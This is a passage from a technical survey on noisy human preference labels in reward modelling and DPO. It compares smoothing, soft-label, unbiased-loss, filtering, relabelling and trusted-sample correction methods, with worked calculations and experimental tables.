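Zhu and colleagues first tested versions of the three-option example with 10 and 20 options and only 60 comparisons. They compared their method, Iterative Data Smoothing, with ordinary training and with a pessimistic method that subtracts a penalty from the scores of rarely compared options. The loss under Iterative Data Smoothing fell and then levelled off, while the other two methods overfitted. As they loosened the KL limit, the policy based on the smoothed scores reached the best possible reward and the other two overoptimized. However, they ran only one random seed, and they note that the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons the sample contains. The pessimistic method was also at a disadvantage because its guarantee requires bounded scores and the test allowed unbounded ones.

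Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Under ordinary training, the models overfitted after one or two passes through the data, but with Iterative Data Smoothing the loss again kept falling. The researchers then trained a 125-million-parameter policy against the best checkpoint from each method. The true reward started to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one.

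The loss curves are weaker evidence than they look. Zhu and colleagues found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each pass, because bad labels in one pass could damage the reward model. That alone would prevent much of the rise in loss that indicates overfitting. The policy results don't have this problem, since each policy used the best checkpoint of a reward model.

#### When the model confirms its own mistakes

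With $\beta$ at 0.7, the human's choice makes up 30% of the label after one update, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. The rest comes from the reward model. Suppose an annotator correctly picks a short answer, but the reward model has learned to favor length and gives that answer a 0.2 probability of being better. The new label is 0.44, which is below 0.5, so training on this pair can no longer teach the reward model that the short answer is better.

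Whether the update helps depends on whether the labels or the predictions are more accurate. If labels are 80% accurate, predictions are 70% accurate and their errors are independent, the label is right in 63% of disagreements. If predictions are instead 90% accurate, the prediction is right in 69% of disagreements.

When label noise is random, a reward model's predictions are more reliable than individual labels because the model can average over thousands of them. But when the labels share a bias, those that go against it are more reliable than the predictions, and the method erases them. The exceptions that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had to memorize, such as short answers that won, would be especially likely to be erased. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, since their simulated labels contained only random noise. They attribute overfitting to variance in the preference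 data but accept that bias may also contribute.

### Soft labels from ten reward models

Another method sets the labels by estimating how strongly people prefer each chosen answer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do this in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, using the ten reward models also described in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They average the ten models' margins to get the preference strength, then apply the logistic function to get the soft label. They train a final reward model on these labels.

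The paper's examples have soft labels from near 0% to near 100%. In one, a user asks how to study efficiently, and the annotator chooses "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The preference strength is −5.86, so the soft label is 0.3%, which almost completely reverses the choice. In another, a user asks about an outdoor running routine and both answers are clarifying questions. The strength is 0.0027, which gives a label of 50%. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address has a strength of 9.16 and a label of 99.99%.

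This loss does not use the recorded choice directly. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers would change the sign of the strength but leave the loss the same. Human judgement affects the loss only through the ten reward models, whose average margin the final model learns to reproduce. Some of the benefit may therefore come from averaging ten models, which would help even if none of the labels were wrong. Any error that all ten models share would carry over into the new labels.

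To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the highest-strength group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. They also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two had about 50% accuracy.

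The result for the lowest tenths doesn't prove that their labels are wrong. Those tenths contain the pairs that most contradict the pattern in the rest of the dataset, and the validation set follows the same pattern. If most annotators had favored long answers for no good reason, correct choices of short answers would also have ended up at the bottom and performed badly on the test. GPT-4's labels are better evidence, as long as GPT-4 doesn't have the same bias.

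In the main experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training reached its highest validation accuracy at about 4,500 steps and then got markedly worse. Accuracy with soft labels stayed stable. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the resulting policies with one from ordinary RLHF, on 100 examples per category:

| Task | Soft labels won | Tie | Soft labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 69 | 24 | 7 |
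| Helpful dialogue | 24 | 60 | 16 |
| Summaries, same source as training | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| Summaries, other sources | 61 | 5 | 34 |

The gain on harmful prompts is too large to be due to chance, but the gain on helpful dialogue could be. On Arena-Hard, the policy with soft labels won 55.3% of comparisons, but its answers were 14% longer, and an AI judge may have favored them for their length. The method also requires training ten extra reward models, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested it at only one size.

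### The unbiased loss for a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate $e$, and every label has the same chance of being wrong, it is possible to construct a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Let $\ell(m)$ be the ordinary loss when the label is correct and $\ell(-m)$ the loss when it is reversed. The corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ has to satisfy two conditions, one for each possible true preference:

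$$(1-e)\,\tilde\ell(m) + e\,\tilde\ell(-m) = \ell(m)$$
$$(1-e)\,\tilde\ell(-m) + e\,\tilde\ell(m) = \ell(-m)$$

Multiplying the top line by $1-e$ and the bottom line by $e$, then subtracting, removes $\tilde\ell(-m)$. What remains is

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the flip rate is 20% and the reward model gives the better answer a margin of 2. The ordinary loss is 0.13 on a correct label and 2.13 on a flipped one. The corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. With 80% of labels correct and 20% flipped, the corrected losses average 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss on clean data.

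*Provably Robust DPO* applies this correction to DPO, under the name rDPO. At a 20% flip rate, rDPO weights the loss for the given label by 1.33 and the loss for the reversed label by −0.33, which amounts to a target probability of 133%. This pushes predictions away from 50%, the opposite of label smoothing, to undo the pull of the wrong labels.

#### Why the variance grows

The correction makes every label louder, including the wrong ones. The slope of the loss that a correct label produces differs from the slope that a flipped one produces by $1/(1-2e)$, compared with 1 for the ordinary loss. Since a share $e$ of labels are flipped, the variance of the slope is

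$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Flip rate | Weight on the given label | Weight on the reversed label | Variance of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 |

Estimating the average slope with the same precision takes more than 13 times as many labels at a 40% flip rate as at 20%. Although the correction restores the size of the margins, it can't recover the information lost to the flips.

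It can also make memorization worse. For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\ell(m) = \ell(m) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,m$$

so each label adds a constant push towards a larger margin. When many labels bear on the same distinction, the pushes from correct and flipped labels balance as they should. When a reward model can fit each pair separately, nothing opposes the push, and the loss falls without limit as the margin grows. A developer who uses this loss has even more reason to stop early.

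Overestimating the flip rate is risky too. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A and 20% of the labels are flipped, so A wins 74% of all labels. Correcting for a 20% flip rate recovers the original 90%, but correcting for 30% gives 110%, which no finite margin can match.

### Unbiased DPO

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, correct the prediction instead of the loss. If the model's clean prediction is $\sigma(m)$, flips would turn it into $(1-e)\sigma(m)+e\,\sigma(-m)$. Unbiased DPO compares this noisy version with the noisy label. Apart from a constant, the loss is

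$$-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{e}{1-e}$$

where the $e$ in $e^m$ is the usual mathematical constant and the $e$ in $a$ is the flip rate. A version for reward models uses the same formula.

This loss has a very different effect when the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label. The table shows how strongly one label pushes its margin up, with a target of 0.9 for label smoothing and a flip rate of 20% for the two corrections.

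| Current margin | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Known-rate correction | Unbiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

At a margin of −5, the gradient of the ordinary loss is close to its maximum. Label smoothing barely reduces it, and the known-rate correction increases it. With Unbiased DPO, the gradient is close to zero. That should prevent much of the memorization of wrong labels, but it also means the model learns almost nothing from correct labels on pairs it gets badly wrong.

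The theory assumes that, without noise, everybody would choose the same answer, so assuming too high a flip rate still gives the right order. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest $a=0.8$, a flip rate of 44%, for developers who don't want to search for a setting. At that setting, however, the loss has no finite best margin for any pair on which more than 56% of labels agree. If 70 of 100 people sincerely prefer answer A, the correct margin is 0.85, but Unbiased DPO would keep increasing it, and the predicted preference would approach certainty. This makes the setting unsuitable for developers who want calibrated predictions or a reward model that reflects real disagreement.

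#### Win rates with 40% of labels flipped

The researchers trained two small language models on dialogue from HH-RLHF and summaries of Reddit posts, and flipped up to 40% of the labels on top of any existing noise. GPT-5 compared answers from the trained policies with those from the starting policy. These are the win rates at 40% flips:

| Method | Llama 3B, dialogue | Llama 3B, summaries | Qwen 1.7B, dialogue | Qwen 1.7B, summaries |
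|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.8% | 56.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 70.9% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 51.9% |
| rDPO (known-rate correction) | 84.4% | 77.3% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.6% | 82.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| Unbiased DPO | 85.6% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 71.3% |

Dr. DPO, which gives more weight to pairs the policy already fits well, did best on one of the four tests. Unbiased DPO beat plain DPO by 15 to 21 points on all four, but rDPO achieved most of the same gain. With 1,000 test prompts, differences of a point or two between methods could be chance. Label smoothing made little difference, as expected, since it only slightly reduces a wrong label's effect on training.

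Unbiased DPO also beat plain DPO when the researchers flipped no labels, by 14 points on Llama's summaries. They attribute this to noise already in the data. Plain DPO may instead have overfitted during the three passes that every method made, and a loss that ignores strongly contradicted labels might have helped even with clean data.

Human annotators and GPT-5 both rated Unbiased DPO above plain DPO, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Three annotators judged answers from the Qwen model trained with 40% flips on 100 of the dialogue prompts. They preferred plain DPO's answers to the starting policy's 62.6% of the time and Unbiased DPO's 67.6% of the time. GPT-5's rates on the same prompts were 62% and 71%. A rescaled version of Unbiased DPO, with the same best solution but larger training steps, was preferred 69% of the time by the humans and 68% by GPT-5. A hundred prompts are too few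 to reliably measure the 5-point gap the annotators found between plain and Unbiased DPO.

The reward-model version also helped in full reinforcement learning. With 40% of the labels flipped, the Qwen policy won 56.5% of dialogue comparisons when trained against the corrected reward model and 48.5% when trained against an ordinary one.

### When flips depend on length

Random flips are the easiest case for these methods. Pan and colleagues criticize corrections that assume a uniform error rate, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested uneven noise by flipping labels more often on pairs with similar scores, though the flips didn't favor any particular kind of answer. At an average flip rate of 40%, Unbiased DPO won 68.0% of comparisons, rDPO 63.7% and plain DPO 56.4%.

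Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF after flipping labels either at random or according to the lengths of the two answers. The length-based flips made shorter answers appear better. The table gives accuracy on test comparisons.

| Flip rate | DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, flips by length | GAPO, flips by length |
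|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.8% | 54.3% | 48.3% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr. DPO, designed for noisy labels, beat plain DPO at every rate of random label flips. When the flips depended on length, it still beat plain DPO at 10%, but from 20% onwards it did worse than both plain DPO and guessing. This is probably because Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy already fits. Once the policy has learned that shorter answers win, it fits the flipped pairs easily, so they gain weight relative to correctly labeled pairs that favor longer answers.

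The figures have no error bars, and plain DPO did worse at 10% length-dependent flips than at 20%, which suggests that chance can move a result by a few points. Cho and colleagues also didn't include Unbiased DPO in this test.

Their own method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), held up better. For each batch of pairs, it briefly shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that most reduces the average margin, and measures how far each pair's margin falls. It then gives less weight in training to pairs whose margins fall far. In a separate experiment with 20% random flips, 30.1% of labels in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs were flipped, so most of the labels GAPO discounted were correct. With 40% length-dependent flips, GAPO's accuracy was only 52.0%, the same as plain DPO's.

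#### Why a single flip rate is not enough

Correcting for noise can make a systematic error worse. Suppose the longer answer is better in half the pairs, labels are flipped only in that half, and everybody would otherwise agree. An overall flip rate of 20% then means a 40% rate in that half, so the better answer wins 60% of the labels when it is longer and 100% when it is shorter. Correcting all the labels for a 20% flip rate turns these figures into 67% and 133%. The reward model then learns to give the better answer a probability of 100% when it is shorter, but only 67% when it is longer.

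At an overall error rate of 40%, annotators choose the wrong answer 80% of the time when the longer one is better. An ordinary reward model would then give the longer answer a 20% chance of winning. The known-rate correction and Unbiased DPO, both set to 40%, would lower that chance towards zero.

The known-rate correction therefore requires every pair to have the same flip rate. Unbiased DPO can handle uneven rates if its flip-rate setting is at least as high as the highest actual rate and every kind of pair has a rate below 50%. Iterative Data Smoothing and preference-strength labels need no flip rate, but they assume the reward models have learned the right pattern from most of the labels. None of the four methods can correct an error that most annotators make on a recognizable kind of pair.

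### Estimating the flip rate

The noisy labels alone aren't enough to determine the flip rate. If 70% of the labels on a pair favor A, it could be that everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels were flipped, or that 90% of people prefer A and 25% were flipped.

Estimating the flip rate from repeated labels requires a further assumption. If all disagreement comes from independent errors at a constant flip rate $e$, two annotators agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$. An agreement rate of 73% then implies a flip rate of about 16%. Real differences in taste would make this estimate too high, and mistakes that annotators share would make it too low.

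*Provably Robust DPO* suggests cross-validation, but the held-out labels may be noisy too. The ordinary held-out loss is then lowest for a model that predicts the noisy labels, so it would tend to select no correction. A developer therefore needs a small set of comparisons with much more reliable labels than the rest. Automatic tools like the one Pan and colleagues used to estimate noise are cheaper, but they count unusual preferences as errors.

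The most direct way to estimate the flip rate is to have experts carefully judge a random sample of the training pairs without seeing the original labels. If they contradict 100 labels out of 500, the estimated flip rate is 20%, give or take about 3.5 points, which is precise enough for a moderate correction. If the estimate is 40%, the margin of error is a little over 4 points, and the multiplier $1/(1-2e)$ could be anywhere from 3.5 to about 9, so the correction would be largely guesswork.

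The developer can use the same audit to check whether one flip rate is enough, by calculating the rate separately for pairs where the longer answer won, for pairs where the shorter one won, and for each topic and group of annotators. Each group needs a few hundred audited pairs. If the rates are similar, the known-rate correction is reasonable. If they differ but all stay well below 50%, a loss like Unbiased DPO's is safer, as long as calibration doesn't matter. If the rate in any group exceeds 50%, no $e$ below one half will recover the right order there, and somebody has to judge those pairs again.

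## Cleaning and relabelling preference datasets

A developer can change the data instead of the loss. A detector, such as a language model, a reward model or a simple rule, flags pairs whose labels look wrong. The developer can then remove each flagged pair, reverse its label, or have somebody judge it again. If the detector flagged a correct label by mistake, removing the pair loses that label and reversing it makes it wrong. Judging a pair again costs money, and the second judge may make the same mistake as the first.

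Suppose 20% of 100,000 labels are wrong at random, and a detector flags 30,000 pairs, half of which are labelled correctly. The table compares the options by effective sample size, $(1-2e)^2M$, assuming that new judgements are wrong 10% of the time.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 100,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| Remove | 70,000 | 5,000 | 51,000 |
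| Reverse | 100,000 | 20,000 | 36,000 |
| Judge again | 100,000 | 8,000 | 71,000 |

Reversing the flagged labels doesn't reduce the number of errors here, because it corrects 15,000 labels and makes another 15,000 wrong. If the 70,000 unflagged pairs stayed the same, reversal would work better than removal only if more than about 70% of the flagged labels were wrong.

### Thirteen cleaning methods

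Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of three kinds:

- Two ask GPT-4o to score both answers, and flag the pair if the rejected answer scores higher.
- Six use reward models. Some train eight reward models on the dataset itself and flag the pairs with the lowest average margins. Others use a committee of six public reward models, and flag a pair if all of them, or more than half, prefer the rejected answer.
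- Five use rules of thumb, such as how many topics a prompt covers or how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer.

They cleaned four datasets, ranging from 8,677 to 160,800 training pairs, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version. A separate reward model scored the policies' answers. For 200 prompts, GPT-4o also compared the answers with those from a policy trained on the original data. The table gives average reward, with the share of wins and ties in brackets.

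| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65.0%) | 8.48 (77.0%) | 6.83 (75.0%) |
| Committee majority, reverse | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55.0%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 (49.0%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73.0%) | 5.66 (47.0%) |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 (57.0%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |

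Removing the pairs that most of the committee flagged was the only one of the 13 methods to raise the average reward on all four datasets. Among methods tested with both removal and reversal, removal gave a higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. The percentages are inflated because they count ties as wins. Two identical policies that tied on 20% of prompts would each score 60%.

A committee of judges can identify wrong labels much more accurately than a single judge. If each judge assesses 75% of pairs correctly and 20% of the labels are wrong, only 43% of the labels that a single judge flags are actually wrong. If six judges make independent errors and flag a label only when most of them disagree with it, 85% of the flagged labels are wrong.

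To find out why reversal did worse, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs the committee flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Neither the original label nor the reversed one is much use on such a pair. Reversal may also have done harm because each model learned to imitate the chosen answers before DPO began, so a mistaken reversal taught it to imitate the worse answer.

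They also suggest that the committee is better at removing pairs where both answers are harmful, because its votes split. That doesn't follow from the majority rule. If six judges voted at random, four or more would vote against the label 34% of the time, while a single judge would vote against it 50% of the time.

Using several judges alone was not enough. When removal required a unanimous committee, it cut the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.27. The majority rule also removes every pair that this rule removes, so such a large drop is hard to explain by label quality. The results have no error bars, and chance differences between training runs may be large.

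It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better labels. One method ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 prompts with the most topics. On HH-RLHF that is less than 4% of the data, yet the reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. Better prompts or a shorter training run could account for some of the gains. The comparison has no control with the same number of pairs removed at random.

Majority removal also worked with other training algorithms, raising the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of eight algorithms and four datasets. These included all four combinations with rDPO, the loss that corrects for a known flip rate. Across five base models, majority removal always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it lowered the reward in five of the ten cases on the other two datasets.

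### Forty million pairs and a few human judges

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger effort, which started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The researchers began with a loop that involved people:

1. Language models wrote notes on each pair: the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for judging it.
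2. Annotators used the notes to judge some of the pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but the final decision was theirs. Their labels are the gold data.
3. A reward model trained on language models' labels predicted the gold labels. For each pair it got wrong, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar pairs that nobody had checked. They retrieved fewer when it was right, for example four if its confidence was 60% and one if it was 95%.
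4. Several language models judged the retrieved pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in their instructions as examples. Each model judged a pair several times, and a vote within and then between models decided the label.

The loop ran eight times and covered fewer than a million pairs. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of around 100,000.

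The next stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. It used the best reward model from the loop and a "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels. If the best reward model disagreed with a pair's original label, the language models judged the pair. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the language models. In all, the researchers kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million.

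An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

#### Why reversal worked this time

Reversal probably helped because the filter was accurate. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 92% of the reversals and with 86% of the labels the filter kept. Yeh and Li had no verified labels, so they could not measure how many of their reversals were right.

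An experiment on an earlier version of the data supports this explanation. The researchers repeated the eight rounds of the loop without human guidance, filtering with only the best reward model and the language models.

| Curation, after eight rounds | Average benchmark score | With reversed pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | – |
| Reward model and language models only | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |

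Reversed labels added 4 points when people had guided the filter and 0.3 when they had not.

Human labels improved the score more when annotators had more information and tools. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points, which could be chance because the sets of pairs being compared already differed by up to 0.6. The notes increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. Relabelling by language models alone added 0.1 points, and showing the models similar gold examples added another 0.9.

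#### Pooling everything

The researchers also trained a reward model on each of almost 40 public datasets and one on all of them together. The model trained on the best single dataset averaged 69.4, and the one trained on all of them averaged 68.9. In another test, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data brought almost no improvement. These results fit the earlier finding that a dataset's relevance to the test can matter more than its size. Combined datasets also contain conflicting preferences, which a single reward model can't fully fit.

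### What the benchmark gains measure

A dataset can score badly because its annotators judged answers by different criteria from those used in the test. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF had the lowest average in the pooling test, 44.8. The reward model trained on it agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena only 41.9% of the time, whereas random errors would have brought it close to 50%. The annotators were told to favor the less harmful answer, while Chatbot Arena visitors were free to vote for the more helpful one.

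The curated data may also resemble the benchmarks more than they reflect what users want. The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers say the benchmark pairs they reviewed also had a clear winner. They acknowledge that following a guideline for each pair may miss minority preferences.

To prevent overlap with the test questions, they removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test prompt. A later search included the answers and looked for runs as short as five. It found more matches, but a language model judged them all to be harmless common phrases. Such searches can still miss reworded questions.

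Overlap between judges is harder to rule out, because GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind one of the benchmarks and GPT-4o helped label the training data. But overlap can't explain all of the gains. On PPE Correctness, which has verifiable answers, the new reward model reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best earlier open reward model. On the researchers' own test set, it matched human judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

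The cleaned data were also useful for training policies. A Llama model averaged 40.9 on four chatbot benchmarks when trained against the new reward model and 34.4 when trained against the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model.

### Keeping only pairs with a large difference

A simpler method needs no outside judge. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on the whole dataset, then train a new one on only the pairs with the largest absolute difference between the first model's two scores.

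Their argument starts from the fact that most pairs have only one label. If a share $p$ of people would prefer the chosen answer, the ordinary loss still treats the choice as certain. At margin $m$, it differs from the loss that uses $p$ by $(1-p)m$. Lin and colleagues treat the two factors as unrelated, so that the average squared gap is

$$\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\bar p)^2\right]\times \overline{m^2}$$

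where a bar means an average over pairs. The part in brackets is smallest when people agree strongly on every pair, hence the advice to choose data with "high and consistent" differences.

But the two factors are closely related, since the method uses the margin to estimate $p$. If $p=\sigma(m)$, the gap is 0.09 at a margin of 0.2, rises to 0.28 at 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at 4. Near ties would then be almost as harmless as obvious pairs, so the theory only weakly supports removing near ties.

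The experiments are more persuasive. GPT-4 judged each of 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the largest differences, it gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, and it agreed with the original labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the smallest differences, it agreed with the labels less than half the time. Policies trained against the filtered reward models also did better. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' answers to the chosen answers in the test set.

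| Policy | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences | Share kept by difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Each subset figure is the best of several sizes, which flatters both kinds of subset compared with the full data.

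Filtering made little difference to the Llama 2 reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, but it raised the average probability the models gave to the chosen answer, which Lin and colleagues call calibrated accuracy. This average rises whenever margins widen, whether or not the extra confidence is justified. The policies may therefore have improved partly because wider margins have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

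#### Hard and contested pairs

The filter may discard the most instructive pairs along with the mislabelled ones. A small difference in scores may mean a near tie, but it may also mean that the reward model misses a serious flaw in one answer and needs the label to learn to detect it. Lin and colleagues saw performance drop when they kept fewer than about 50% to 60% of pairs, and they think the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference.

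Filters that compare a label with a prediction can erase real disagreement about contested pairs. If people split 70 to 30 and the judges side with the majority, removing every label that contradicts the judges makes the vote look unanimous, and no finite reward margin is then large enough to fit the labels exactly. Selection by absolute reward difference avoids this because the difference is the same whichever response the label prefers. For the same reason, it will keep a mislabelled pair if the reward model is confident that the label is wrong.

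### Correcting AI labels with a trusted sample

A developer who has a few human labels and can get any number of labels from an AI judge can use the human labels to measure the judge's bias. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. People have also judged 400 of those pairs, and on these the judge picks the longer answer 61% of the time and people pick it 51% of the time. Subtracting the 10-point difference from 60% gives an estimate that people would pick the longer answer in 50% of all the pairs.

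This correction is limited because it depends on only 400 pairs. If the judge and the people disagree on 14% of them, the corrected estimate has a typical error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Adding AI labels for another million pairs would not reduce the corrected estimate's error below 1.8 points.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply the same idea to the gradients that train a model. At each step they calculate one gradient from the AI labels on a large batch, and two more from the AI labels and the human labels on a small batch. The difference between the last two estimates the AI judge's bias. Earlier methods subtract all of it. Frankel and colleagues subtract only a share $a$, and show that with unlimited AI labels the best share is

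$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ measures the noise in the human gradient that the AI labels can't remove. This accepts some bias in return for less noise. In the length example, with noise of 1.8 points, the best correction is about 97% of the difference for a bias of 10 points, but only 24% for a bias of 1 point. With 40,000 human labels instead of 400, it would be 97% even for the smaller bias. The method adjusts $a$ during training, since nobody knows the bias in advance.

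They tested this by training the scoring layer of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, with trusted labels on 5% of the pairs and a weaker reward model's labels on the rest.

| Source of AI labels | Agreement with trusted labels | Trusted labels only | Both, uncorrected | Full correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
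| GPT-2 large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Mixing in uncorrected AI labels did more harm than good for the two worst judges. ABC-Align was the most accurate in every row. In the last row, the judge's scoring layer was untrained, so its labels carried no information about which answer was better, yet they seem to have raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. The extra pairs may have made training steadier regardless of how they were labelled, so some of the improvement in the other rows may not come from the information in the judges' labels either.

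Not all the trusted labels in the experiments came from humans. This test used an earlier Skywork dataset, which mixes human preferences with synthetic data. Another test trained a policy with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels all come from a language model. In that test, ABC-Align reached 72% accuracy with trusted labels on 5% of the pairs, while training on trusted labels alone reached 68% with six times as many.

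### When the judges share the model's mistakes

Cleaning can make a dataset much worse if the judge has the same bias as the labels. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 100 pairs, and annotators choose it in 70 of them. A judge that always prefers the longer answer will flag those 70 correct labels. Removing them leaves only the 30 wrong labels, and reversing them makes all 100 wrong. Six such judges would unanimously flag the same labels, and an evaluator with the same bias would score the result as an improvement.

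Public reward models are far from independent of one another. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or very similar training data. At least four of the six judges on Yeh and Li's committee belong to this family, and so does the reward model that scored their policies. GPT-4o's comparisons are therefore more independent evidence that the committee helped than the reward model's scores are.

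The Skywork researchers' checks suggest that a related judge can add little. People agreed with 69% of the labels that one of the team's earlier reward models kept and 57% of those it reversed. For a second earlier model, the figures were 72% and 61%. If the models' errors had been independent, requiring both to agree would have raised these figures to about 82% and 73%. Combining them gave 71% and 60%, no better than the second model alone.

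The final Skywork filter did better, but it has the same weak point. If the label and the best reward model both favor a long, poor answer, the pair never reaches the language models, and only the gold reward model can reject it. The 86% agreement on kept pairs is an average, so most labels could still be wrong within some group of pairs.

In the extreme case, the model being trained labels the pairs itself. If it uses its current probabilities as labels, every label matches its prediction, so the gradient is zero and it learns nothing. If it turns those probabilities into definite choices, training widens every margin in the direction the model already prefers, even when that preference is wrong.

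A trusted sample can break this circularity only if its labels are free of the shared mistake and it contains enough of the affected pairs. If the mistake affects 1% of comparisons, a trusted sample of 500 will contain about five affected pairs, too few to distinguish the mistake reliably from ordinary disagreement.

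## Updating annotation guidelines and collecting new comparisons

A label that was right when the annotator made it can become wrong later if the developer changes the rules for how the model should behave. Cleaning the dataset by auditing labels against the original instructions will not find this problem, because the label was correct under those instructions.

Developers revise these rules. OpenAI, for example, publishes dated versions of its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave. According to the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Outdated comparisons are one of many possible reasons.

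### When a correct label goes out of date

Suppose a developer tells annotators to prefer friendly answers. A user wants a recipe, and annotators prefer an answer that begins "As a keen cook, I love this one" to a plainer answer with the same recipe. The developer then adds a rule to the guidelines that the chatbot must not claim personal experiences. The plainer answer is now the right choice in this pair and every pair like it.

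The dataset contains 10,000 such pairs, 9,000 labelled under the old rule and 1,000 under the new one. Annotators follow whichever rule is in force 90% of the time. The plainer answer therefore won 900 of the 9,000 old comparisons and 900 of the 1,000 new ones, which is 18% of the total:

$$0.9\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.9 = 0.18$$

A reward model that fits these labels gives the plainer answer a margin of about −1.5 and still teaches the old rule.

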